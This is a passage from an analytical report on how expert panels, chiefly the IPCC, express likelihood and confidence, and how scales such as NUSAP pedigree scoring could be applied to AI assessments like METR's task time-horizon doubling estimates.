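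Past performance may not show which model to keep. Thompson and colleagues report a study by Linda Mearns and others that compared pairs of climate models with North American weather from 1980 to 2005. The pair that best reproduced the Southwest monsoon did worst on summer rain in the Northeast.

### The 2024 proposal for AI safety writers

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) suggested that AI safety researchers adopt all ten of the IPCC's terms, including the three extra ones, especially in position papers and writing for the public. Climate scientists had used and refined the terms for about thirty years in a field that outsiders often misunderstood, and Egg Syntax argued that a second vocabulary would add to the confusion. Egg Syntax still thought that a plain number was usually better, and offered the terms for cases where a writer would use a word anyway.

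The main objection, from the author, was that the scale stops too early at both ends. In discussions of AI risk, people sometimes need to distinguish 99 percent from 99.99 percent. The problem is worse at the bottom, where "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a million. For the same catastrophe, those two probabilities give expected losses that differ by a factor of ten thousand. Egg Syntax replied that such extreme estimates should be given as numbers, which seems right.

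Even a less extreme term can mislead when the harm is great. The IPCC's scale calls a 20 percent chance of disaster "unlikely", though hardly anyone would board an aeroplane that had a 20 percent chance of crashing. James Painter, who studies how journalists report climate risk, warned in Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) that policymakers who hear "low probability" may conclude they needn't worry. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating a risk both ways, for instance as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two.

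One commenter wanted writers to put the number in brackets after the word, which is close to the format that Budescu found more effective. Another noted that British officials already use the PHIA probability yardstick, whose ranges don't overlap. Egg Syntax leaned towards the IPCC's nested ranges, because researchers more often want to say that a probability is at least 66 percent than that it is between 56 and 70 percent. This is a fair account of what writers want, but Budescu's results are about readers, and he thinks separate ranges serve them better.

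A panel that adopted the terms would first have to find out what odds each member has in mind, which Kent's board failed to do. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also note that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which separate estimates would not correct if every member used the same model.

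The proposal seems to have had little effect. About a year after it appeared, the AI Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page listed it with 15 points and one comment, although the related site LessWrong had a longer discussion. The three AI assessments published since then did not adopt the IPCC's definitions. A government summary of the latest safety report, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, lists the possible courses of AI progress without giving their probabilities.

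## Confidence scales and how they combine with likelihood

On many questions about AI, a panel could not agree on a probability, so it could not assign a likelihood term. It could still use a confidence scale to tell readers how good the evidence is.

### The IPCC's grid

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings form a grid of nine cells, with confidence highest where evidence is robust and agreement is high. The authors then rate their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high.

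Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the choice of confidence level partly to judgement, so two teams may assign different levels to findings with the same evidence and agreement. For some combinations of evidence and agreement, teams may want to give only "summary terms", such as "limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
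| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | No instruction | No instruction | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms |
| Low agreement | Summary terms | No instruction | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise summary terms |

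*Instructions from Mastrandrea and colleagues.*

Three cells have no instruction. One of them is medium evidence with low agreement, where several disputes about AI probably belong.

The wording also depends on how well the authors understand the quantity. If they know little about the process behind it, they should explain the factors that govern it without giving a confidence level or a probability. If it could be positive or negative, they should describe the conditions for each. They can give a confidence level once they know the direction of an effect or its order of magnitude. When they give a probability, they may omit the confidence level, because a probability already requires high or very high confidence. A "likely" with no confidence level in an IPCC report therefore implies high or very high confidence, which most readers probably don't know.

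Teams must also explain in the chapter how they weighed the evidence and the agreement, in what is called a "traceable account". They should report findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern. If one finding depends on another, they should grade the two separately.

Confidence is now a purely verbal grade, but in the IPCC's 2007 report "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues now tell readers not to interpret confidence as a probability, so the phrase means different things in reports a few years apart.

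The 2010 guidance still appears to be in force. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) noted that the IPCC had not updated it despite complaints about inconsistent use. Al Khourdajie's *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (2025) still described it as the guide for IPCC authors, with work on the Seventh Assessment Report under way. In February the IPCC (2026) held two workshops to prepare advice for that report's authors. A slide from the joint session (IPCC, 2026) gives "confidence language" as an example of what an assessment requires, so the scale seems likely to stay.

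### Boxes for well-studied disputes

A single confidence grade can hide why a panel is unsure. "Medium confidence" could describe three studies that agree or thirty that conflict. A government can fund more studies in the first case, but in the second, someone has to find out why the results differ.

In their 2000 guidance for the IPCC, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider gave these situations separate names. IPBES, the biodiversity panel, uses almost the same four categories.

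| Evidence | Agreement | Moss and Schneider | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | High | Well established | Well established |
| Little | High | Established but incomplete | Established but incomplete |
| Much | Low | Competing explanations | Unresolved |
| Little | Low | Speculative | Inconclusive |

"Competing explanations" is a more useful name for structural uncertainty than "unresolved" because it makes clear that experts have rival accounts of the process. "Unresolved" could equally describe studies that measured the same thing badly. The IPCC's grid also has a cell for this situation, robust evidence with low agreement, but IPCC authors may convert the cell into a confidence level, and the summary then omits the reason for their doubt. With the four boxes, however, authors must call the evidence either much or little, when it is often somewhere in between.

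Medicine uses a different scheme, GRADE, which rates the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or contradictory studies, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. GRADE has no separate score for agreement among experts. This makes it harder for experts' confidence to inflate the rating of weak trials, but conflicting results and poor methods can lead to the same "low" rating.

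### What agreement measures

Agreement could mean that different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, or that most experts hold the same opinion. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, use a group of coin experts to show why either might matter. If every expert puts the chance of heads at one half, the group's average is one half. The average is the same if half of them are certain of heads and the rest are certain of tails, but it deserves more trust when the experts agree.

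Agreement among several experts is stronger evidence for a claim if they reached their opinions separately. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each of five experts judges such claims correctly 70 percent of the time. If they work independently and all five say the claim is true, the odds that it is true are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6 percent. If all five relied on the same data set and so are always right or wrong together, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, and the probability is 70 percent. A panel that only counts how many experts agree would record high agreement in both cases.

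AI experts often rely on the same sources. Researchers at the same company see results from unreleased models, so their agreement may reflect better evidence than outsiders have, but they are also judging their own employer's products. Labour economists often use the same ranking of jobs by exposure to AI (how much of the work AI could do), and an error in the ranking would carry over into every study that uses it. Climate models that share simplifications pose the same problem.

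The IPCC's guidance addresses independence only partly. Mastrandrea and colleagues regard evidence as strongest when several independent lines of research support a finding, but they set no such test for agreement. They also count consistency as part of the evidence, so conflicting studies can lower a finding's rating for both evidence and agreement. An AI panel could avoid some of these problems by stating how many separate data sets and methods support the agreement it reports.

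### AI and young people's jobs

The effect of AI on employment is a good test of the grid because two careful studies seem to contradict each other. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. From late 2022, when AI chatbots began to spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, fell by about 15 percent relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and found almost no effect.

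The two results may both be right. The American figure compares groups, so it does not measure how many jobs disappeared. If the number of young people in exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while the number in other jobs grew from 100 to 118, that would also be a relative decline of 15 percent. The Danish study averaged over workers of all ages, which could hide a drop among the youngest. Danish employers may also respond more slowly, or the American drop may have another cause, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies after interest rates rose.

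For the broad claim that AI has reduced young people's employment in exposed jobs, the evidence is perhaps medium, since the data are very good but cover few countries and a short period, and agreement is low. The IPCC guidance gives no instruction for this combination, so a team could choose "low confidence" or "medium confidence", or print the summary terms "medium evidence, low agreement". In Moss and Schneider's scheme, the claim would fall in the "competing explanations" box. Under GRADE, both studies would start at low because they are observational, and the conflict between them might take the rating down to very low, which could lead a reader to think that nobody had studied the question properly.

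A panel would do better to split the claim. It could say with some confidence that in the United States, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell relative to other jobs. It could then grade separately whether AI was the cause, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend for findings that depend on one another. Whether the same will happen elsewhere depends on how labour markets absorb AI, on which the economists in the UN panel's survey mostly disagreed. For that question, the panel could omit the grade and describe the conditions under which each result would hold.

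### Two scales in one sentence

The IPCC often combines a confidence level with a likelihood term. In 2013, for example, it reported with medium confidence that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere.

A confidence level can show how much evidence supports a likelihood. Bradley and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which someone must state the chance of heads for an untested coin, and then for a coin that has come up heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. One half is a natural answer for each, but only the second has much evidence behind it. Similarly, the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity (the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air) in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. The range was 1.5 to 4.5°C each time, although the IPCC had far more research to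 draw on by 2013. A confidence level can record this progress even when the range doesn't change.

Interpretations differ on what the confidence level qualifies. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* recounts that some IPCC authors interviewed by Janzwood treated the confidence and likelihood scales as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement on the quality of the probability. Margherita Harris argues in a doctoral thesis that no sound interpretation of "confidence" and "likelihood" fits everything the IPCC guidance recommends.

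Katharine Mach and three co-authors studied how teams had used the terms in the Fifth Assessment Report. Their 2017 study found that teams related the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how. Three of the four researchers had helped write the 2010 guidance, so they were partly evaluating their own work. They proposed that assessment authors report likelihood alone where they can. This would be simpler, but it would hide the difference in evidence between a tested coin and an untested one.

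*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, by Astrid Kause and colleagues, describes a 2018 survey of experts working on the next round of reports. About 81 percent of the physical scientists who answered said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, against 53 percent of the social scientists and 50 percent of the engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact gap is uncertain. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A panel on AI and jobs would face the same difficulty, because economists with different models of the labour market cannot easily express their dispute as a grade.

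The survey also asked experts to assign confidence levels to seven cells of the grid. They gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement, perhaps because the guidance explains evidence in more detail. Only 12 percent declined to assign a level when there was little evidence and low agreement, although the guidance asks for summary terms instead in that case.

Kause and colleagues then showed the experts combinations of confidence and likelihood terms and asked what probabilities they stood for. The confidence level changed the range of probabilities that the experts thought a likelihood term covered, although it should not.

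| Combination | Share of experts' ranges that fell within the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

*Figures from Kause and colleagues.*

With "medium confidence", the experts' ranges became wider and moved towards 50 percent. The experts seem to have taken the label as a reason to discount the probability. That is a sensible reaction to weak evidence, but if the IPCC had already allowed for the weakness when it chose the likelihood term, they discounted the probability twice.

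### Nested sets of probabilities

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill propose combining the two scales by attaching the confidence level to the probability itself. Someone who is fairly sure that a guest will arrive between six and seven can be surer that the guest will arrive between five and nine. Similarly, a panel can state a probability with more confidence if it widens the range.

They represent this with sets of probability functions. A probability function gives a probability to every possible outcome. For climate sensitivity it is a curve, and the area under the curve between two temperatures is the probability that the true value lies between them. The procedure then runs as follows:

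1. The authors sort the possible curves by plausibility. P₀ holds the most plausible ones, P₁ the next tier, and so on down to the curves that the evidence more or less rules out.
2. They build sets that grow by one tier at a time: L₀ = P₀, L₁ = P₀ ∪ P₁, L₂ = P₀ ∪ P₁ ∪ P₂. Each set contains all the smaller ones.
3. They give each set a confidence level, higher for larger sets, because a larger set is more likely to contain the right curve.
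4. To report on an outcome A at a given level, they find the lowest and the highest probability that any curve in that set gives to A. The range is [min p(A), max p(A)], over all p in the set.
5. They translate the range into a likelihood term.

The best estimates might put the chance of rain tomorrow between 40 and 60 percent. The next set might widen this range to 30 to 70 percent, and the one after that to 10 to 90 percent. Complete confidence requires a range of 0 to 100 percent, which is certain to be right but too wide to help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

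In 2013 the IPCC found with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C. It found with medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to be above 6°C. Bradley and colleagues drew five probability curves that roughly reproduce these findings. Two of the curves form the medium-confidence set, and all five form the high-confidence set.

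| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence, two curves | High confidence, five curves |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1°C | 0–1%, exceptionally unlikely | 0–5%, extremely unlikely (published) |
| Above 6°C | 0–10%, very unlikely (published) | 0–20%, unlikely |

*Probabilities from Bradley and colleagues, rounded.*

For values above 6°C, one curve in the smaller set gives a probability of almost zero and the other just under 10 percent, so the label is "very unlikely". The larger set adds a curve with a fatter tail, which gives 20 percent. For values from 1.5 to 4.5°C, the five curves give probabilities from a little over 60 percent to nearly 100 percent, which is close enough to "likely".

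The two unpublished entries depend on the choice of curves, but part of the result follows from the IPCC's findings alone. If sensitivity has at least a 66 percent chance of lying between 1.5 and 4.5°C, it has at most a 34 percent chance of exceeding 6°C. The IPCC had high confidence in the first claim, so it should also have high confidence in the second. Yet it gave only medium confidence to its own statement that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10 percent. On the nested-sets reading, these confidence levels are consistent because "at most 10 percent" is a stronger claim than "at most 34 percent" and warrants less confidence. They would seem contradictory if a confidence level belonged to the outcome.

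Panels could use such arithmetic to check their findings against each other, but they would have to be careful when combining them. Suppose a panel has high confidence that attackers will likely obtain a certain AI model, and high confidence that the model will likely be good enough for their purpose. If each probability is at least 66 percent, the probability of both together could be as low as 32 percent, so the panel could not assume that the combination is likely.

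### Higher stakes, higher confidence

A minister who receives two ranges for the same outcome has to choose between them. Under Brian Hill's rule, the decision-maker uses the smaller set of probability functions when the stakes are low and the larger set when they are high. Frank Knight had already observed that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself.

Under the standard theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Multiplying every gain and loss by 100,000 leaves the choice unchanged. Bradley and colleagues compare boarding a bus without a ticket to building a nuclear plant near a town. Both carry a small and vaguely known risk, of an inspector in the first case and an accident in the second. It seems reasonable to demand better evidence about the plant, even if the two choices differ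 only in scale.

Hill's rule allows this. After the stakes have determined the set, the decision-maker can apply a cautious test such as maximin expected utility, which values an option at its worst expected result over all the functions in the set:

V(f) = min EU_p(f), over all p in the chosen set.

Suppose an investment gains 15 if climate sensitivity is at or below 6°C and loses 100 if it is above. If the probability of a loss is p, the expected result is 15(1 − p) − 100p = 15 − 115p. At medium confidence p is at most 0.10, so the worst expected result is a gain of 3.5. At high confidence p can reach 0.20, so the worst is a loss of 8. Someone investing thousands in a seaside cabin might settle for medium confidence and buy, while a government investing billions in a harbour on the same terms might require high confidence and refuse.

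Most other theories that use confidence in decisions need it as a number, to weight one probability function against another. Hill's rule needs only a ranking, which is all the IPCC's levels provide. They don't specify whether high confidence is twice or five times medium confidence.

It also divides the work sensibly, with scientists stating the range at each confidence level and decision-makers supplying the stakes and their own degree of caution. A panel that reports only one range at one level has partly decided for its readers how cautious to be. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend reporting at more than one level where the evidence allows, and asking policymakers early on which levels they need. This works only if "high confidence" means the same thing to every chapter team, and the IPCC has no scale that would ensure it does.

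Defenders of the standard theory see no need for a separate confidence scale. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, advises people without firm probabilities to make the best estimates they can and calculate as usual. This advice is practical when the estimates have some basis, but a minister asked to spend billions on a colleague's guess could reasonably object.

### Objections and other readings

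*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* questions what the curves in the nested-sets proposal represent. If they are candidates for the real chances in nature, confidence can coherently be the authors' degree of belief that the set contains the true one. But climate sensitivity has a definite value, and the published curves mostly describe scientists' lack of knowledge about that value.

The curves might instead describe what a reasonable person could believe after seeing all the evidence. The critic replies that panels don't have such curves to sort. Even for climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied this way for decades, there have been very few attempts to combine all the evidence into one curve, and one of the first ambitious ones dates from 2020. No one has found a principled way to rank such curves by plausibility either.

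A panel could also take its curves from individual studies. But each study uses only part of the evidence, so no one holds its curve as a final opinion, and the critic considers a range from the lowest to the highest curve meaningless. The critic would rather combine all the evidence, as the IPCC did informally in 2021. It put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, likely between 2.5 and 4°C and very likely between 2 and 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end of the very likely range.

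Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, answered that they had never committed to one procedure for producing the confidence levels, and that the IPCC had already used a version of the disputed procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report. They blamed part of the criticism on an "overzealous Bayesianism", the insistence that every state of knowledge must reduce to a single probability function. They also defended trading precision for confidence. This defense seems right, since someone who isn't sure that a place is in Paris can be more confident that it is in France without doing any new research.

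The objection about ranking is harder to answer for AI. A panel on loss of control has no existing set of curves, and its members would disagree about which curves were plausible for the same reasons they disagree about the risk. Nested sets would then mostly reflect the same disagreement, though allowing a range of probabilities at least avoids forcing a single figure on members who reject it. The proposal looks more useful where members share a measurement, such as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A panel could then give a narrow range for next year at medium confidence and a wider one at high confidence.

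Dethier instead interprets IPCC sentences such as "very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence)" to mean that the best available method gives a probability of 10 percent or less, and that the authors have moderate trust in the method. The confidence level does not indicate what the probability would be if the method were wrong. This interpretation is probably closer to what many authors intend, but it gives a minister no second figure to plan for.

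In the conference abstract *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, Jebeile and Drouet (2014) questioned whether it is rational to use both a confidence scale and a likelihood scale, which they described as products of conflicting methods. They planned to compare the scales with formal theories of rational belief and to show how authors could avoid using both, but the abstract reports no results.

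Climate scientists have also proposed a rival to Hill's rule. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) propose that planners should act on a scientific claim only after a diverse group of experts judges that it has passed a threshold of confidence. They discuss an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from the Antarctic ice sheet, and warn that acting too early on new results can lead to bad investments and abrupt reversals. In *Responses to Community Comments* (2024), replying to the climate scientist Robert Kopp, they object to including processes too poorly understood for robust projections.

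The two rules give opposite advice about a possible disaster that scientists barely understand. With a threshold, planners leave it out until the evidence improves. With Hill's rule, the high stakes require them to consult a larger set of probabilities, which may include some that make the disaster fairly likely. A threshold could exclude loss of control over AI, for example, until it was too late to act, which is the evidence dilemma again. But if the larger set under Hill's rule includes nearly every probability from 0 to 100 percent, a maximin test considers only the worst of them and could justify almost any precaution, however expensive. Some versions use a weighted average of the worst and best expected results instead, but then someone has to choose the weights.

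## Pedigree matrices: scoring where a number comes from

A confidence level grades a whole finding, so readers can't tell from it which of the numbers behind the finding is weakest. NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, grades the numbers one at a time. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) proposes that anyone who gives policymakers a numeral should attach the other four items to it.

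A Dutch estimate of paint emissions shows how the five parts fit together. In 1998, paint in the Netherlands gave off about 52,000 tonnes of volatile organic compounds, the solvents that evaporate as it dries. The numeral is 52 and the unit is thousands of tonnes a year. The spread is 15 percent either way, the likely error if the calculation is sound. The assessment is an expert's judgement of how far to trust the figure, perhaps that it is more likely too low than too high. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the figure and how well they checked it.

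Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues write in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* that spread, which statisticians already report, measures only inexactness, while assessment covers unreliable methods and pedigree covers ignorance. A number can have a small spread and a poor pedigree. For example, ten friends who half-remember the same magazine article may give nearly the same height for a mountain, though none of them has looked it up.

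### From scores to strength

The matrix that van der Sluijs and colleagues used for the paint figures has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 4.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity | Large sample, measured directly | Best available practice | Checked against independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Good fit | Small sample, measured directly | Reliable and commonly accepted | Checked against independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
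| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, limited consensus on reliability | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, unknown reliability | Weak or indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | No check |

*Adapted from van der Sluijs and colleagues.*

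The criteria are independent of each other. Someone might estimate how many people live in a house by counting the toothbrushes in the bathroom. The empirical basis is good because the count is direct, but toothbrushes are only a proxy for people, and the validation score is 0 until someone checks the estimate, for example by asking a neighbour.

To get the strength of a number, van der Sluijs and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1:

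strength = (proxy + empirical basis + method + validation) / 16

In the paint study, experts scored twelve inputs to the calculation, and could give half points. Five of them show the range.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Sales of paint to industry | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
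| Solvent content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner added by do-it-yourself painters | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

*Scores from van der Sluijs and colleagues.*

### The diagnostic diagram

A weak input does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. In the diagnostic diagram, an input's height therefore shows how much it contributes to the uncertainty in the result, and its horizontal position shows its strength, with strong inputs on the left and weak ones on the right. The inputs to worry about are at the top right.

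The height comes from a sensitivity analysis. If someone multiplies the tonnage of imported paint by its solvent content, and the tonnage could be off by 5 percent and the solvent content by 20 percent, the squares of these errors approximately add. The solvent content then accounts for 400/(25 + 400), or 94 percent, of the variance, so better import statistics would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

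An influential input with high strength, at the top left, is less of a problem. People have measured it well and it still varies, so the spread in the result reflects real variation.

For the paint emissions, van der Sluijs and colleagues interviewed experts about possible errors and biases, then asked them to score each input and give a probability distribution for it. They fed these distributions into a simulation, and 95 percent of the simulated totals lay within 15 percent of the average. The diagram showed that the most troublesome input was the assumed solvent content of imported paint, which nobody had checked. This weakness could not be seen from the 15 percent range. The interviews also turned up 15 possible sources of error, five disputable assumptions and four possible motives for bias in how people had produced the data.

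The second case study examined a much larger model, TIMER, which simulates the world's energy use with about 300 variables. Its results were used in a set of emission scenarios for the IPCC. The researchers varied the inputs between half and one and a half times their normal values to find which most affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. Nineteen experts then reviewed 39 of the parameters, grouped into 18 clusters. The review included a fifth criterion, theoretical understanding, because theory about the energy system was still at an early stage.

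Three inputs were close to the danger zone: changes in economic structure, the population scenario, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves by itself. All three depend on how societies will develop, which no one can measure in advance.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn that if people understand something poorly, they have probably also modelled it poorly, so a weak input that looks harmless might matter more in a better model. Their example is the variable for nuclear fuel depletion, which scored between almost nothing and weak and had a moderate influence on the result.

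### Scoring assumptions

Many of the choices behind a figure are assumptions rather than numbers. The third case study dealt with two indicators in the Dutch government's National Environmental Outlook. Analysts calculate these indicators by feeding the output of one computer model into the next. The models rarely fit together neatly, so the analysts make assumptions wherever one model connects to another. To score these assumptions, the researchers used a different matrix, with scores from 0 to 2.

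| Criterion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Plausible | Acceptable | Fictive or speculative |
| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Several would | Few would |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Several would | Few would |
| Alternatives available | Hardly any | A limited choice | Ample choice |
| Effect of limited time, money and so on | Hardly any | Moderate | The analyst would otherwise have assumed something quite different |
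| Effect of the analyst's views and interests | Hardly any | Moderate | Considerable |
| Influence on the result | Local only | Largely determines one link of the chain | Largely determines the indicator |

*Adapted from van der Sluijs and colleagues.*

The sixth row covers values. An analyst who hopes a technology will succeed may choose the more favourable of two defensible assumptions without noticing, while a reader who hopes it will fail would choose the other. Scoring this openly helps readers find the bias but doesn't remove it.

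For "change in length of the growth season", the researchers listed 23 assumptions, and workshop participants picked out the seven most important. The weakest were the choice of climate model and the assumption that the economic and emission scenarios suited the purpose. For deaths and hospital admissions due to ozone, there were 24 assumptions, 14 of them important. One of the weakest was that all the uncertainty in the indicator came from a single quantity, the extra risk from exposure to ozone. Calculating a spread could not have revealed this weakness, because the calculation itself relied on the assumption.

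The experts had to estimate each assumption's influence by judgement. Unlike a parameter, which can be changed by entering a new value, an assumption often can't be changed without building a new model, and there was no time to do that.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete suits this kind of scrutiny. The 2026 safety report's figure of about seven months and the UN panel's 4.6 months for the recent period both go back to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

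1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve for each model. If a task takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.
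4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a trend line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The parameter β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to METR's early 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50 percent.

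In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

### A NUSAP record for the doubling time

| Part | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 |
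|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Unit | Calendar months in which the 50 percent time horizon of leading models doubles, on METR's software tasks | The same |
| Spread | 5.3–7.3 | 3.5–5.3 |
| Assessment | A fair average of past growth, probably too slow for the present | About the right size, but sensitive to the choice of tasks and starting year |
| Pedigree | Proxy 2, empirical basis 2.5, method 2, validation 2 | The same |

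*Numerals and spreads converted from METR's figures in days. The assessment and the pedigree scores are the writer's own illustration, with no expert workshop behind them.*

Recording the unit prevents more mistakes than any other field. The Coast FM news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's finding that task length doubles every seven months as AI "getting twice as good" in that time. Doubling task length doesn't mean doubling quality. The horizon measures how hard a task is, in hours of human work, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also points out that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

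The proxy gets a 2 because human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall but unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

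The empirical basis scores 2.5, midway between direct measurement and derived data, because the two halves of the data differ a great deal. METR measures the AI's successes directly and repeatedly, but for 29 percent of the tasks it has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. Of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five. When METR (2026) examined its own modelling in March, it found that four in five individual human attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and four in five expert estimates were within a factor of four.

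A score of 2 for method seems fair. METR publishes its code and results, and several outsiders have redone the analysis, but they don't agree that it is the right one. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and predicted held-out results better. METR itself found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent, and it had already corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some of them by a similar but smaller amount. Opinions of the graph differ widely. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

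Validation also gets a 2. The reanalyses use METR's own data, and the new set of tasks overlaps heavily with the old. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, which supports the shorter doubling time. But these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

The four scores add up to 8.5, which gives a strength of 0.53. The doubling time therefore scores well above the guesses about paint thinner and below the sales statistics.

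These scores assume that the reader wants to know about software work. If a minister takes 4.3 months as the speed of AI progress in general, the numeral and the spread stay the same, but the proxy and validation scores both drop to 1 and the strength falls to 0.41. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

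### Which inputs matter

The diagnostic diagram is more informative here than the single strength, because the weak inputs do different amounts of damage to different results.

| Input or choice | Effect on models' time horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in human times | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way | Under 10 percent |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 165 or 131 days since 2023 |
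| Starting year of the trend | None | 196, 131 or 89 days |

*Figures from METR and ErnestScribbler. The 89 days is METR's estimate for the trend since 2024.*

The first row comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final figures. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, every horizon is too long by c as well. Because log(c·h) = log c + log h, this moves the whole trend line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The doubling time therefore doesn't change, even if c is large enough to make each horizon badly wrong.

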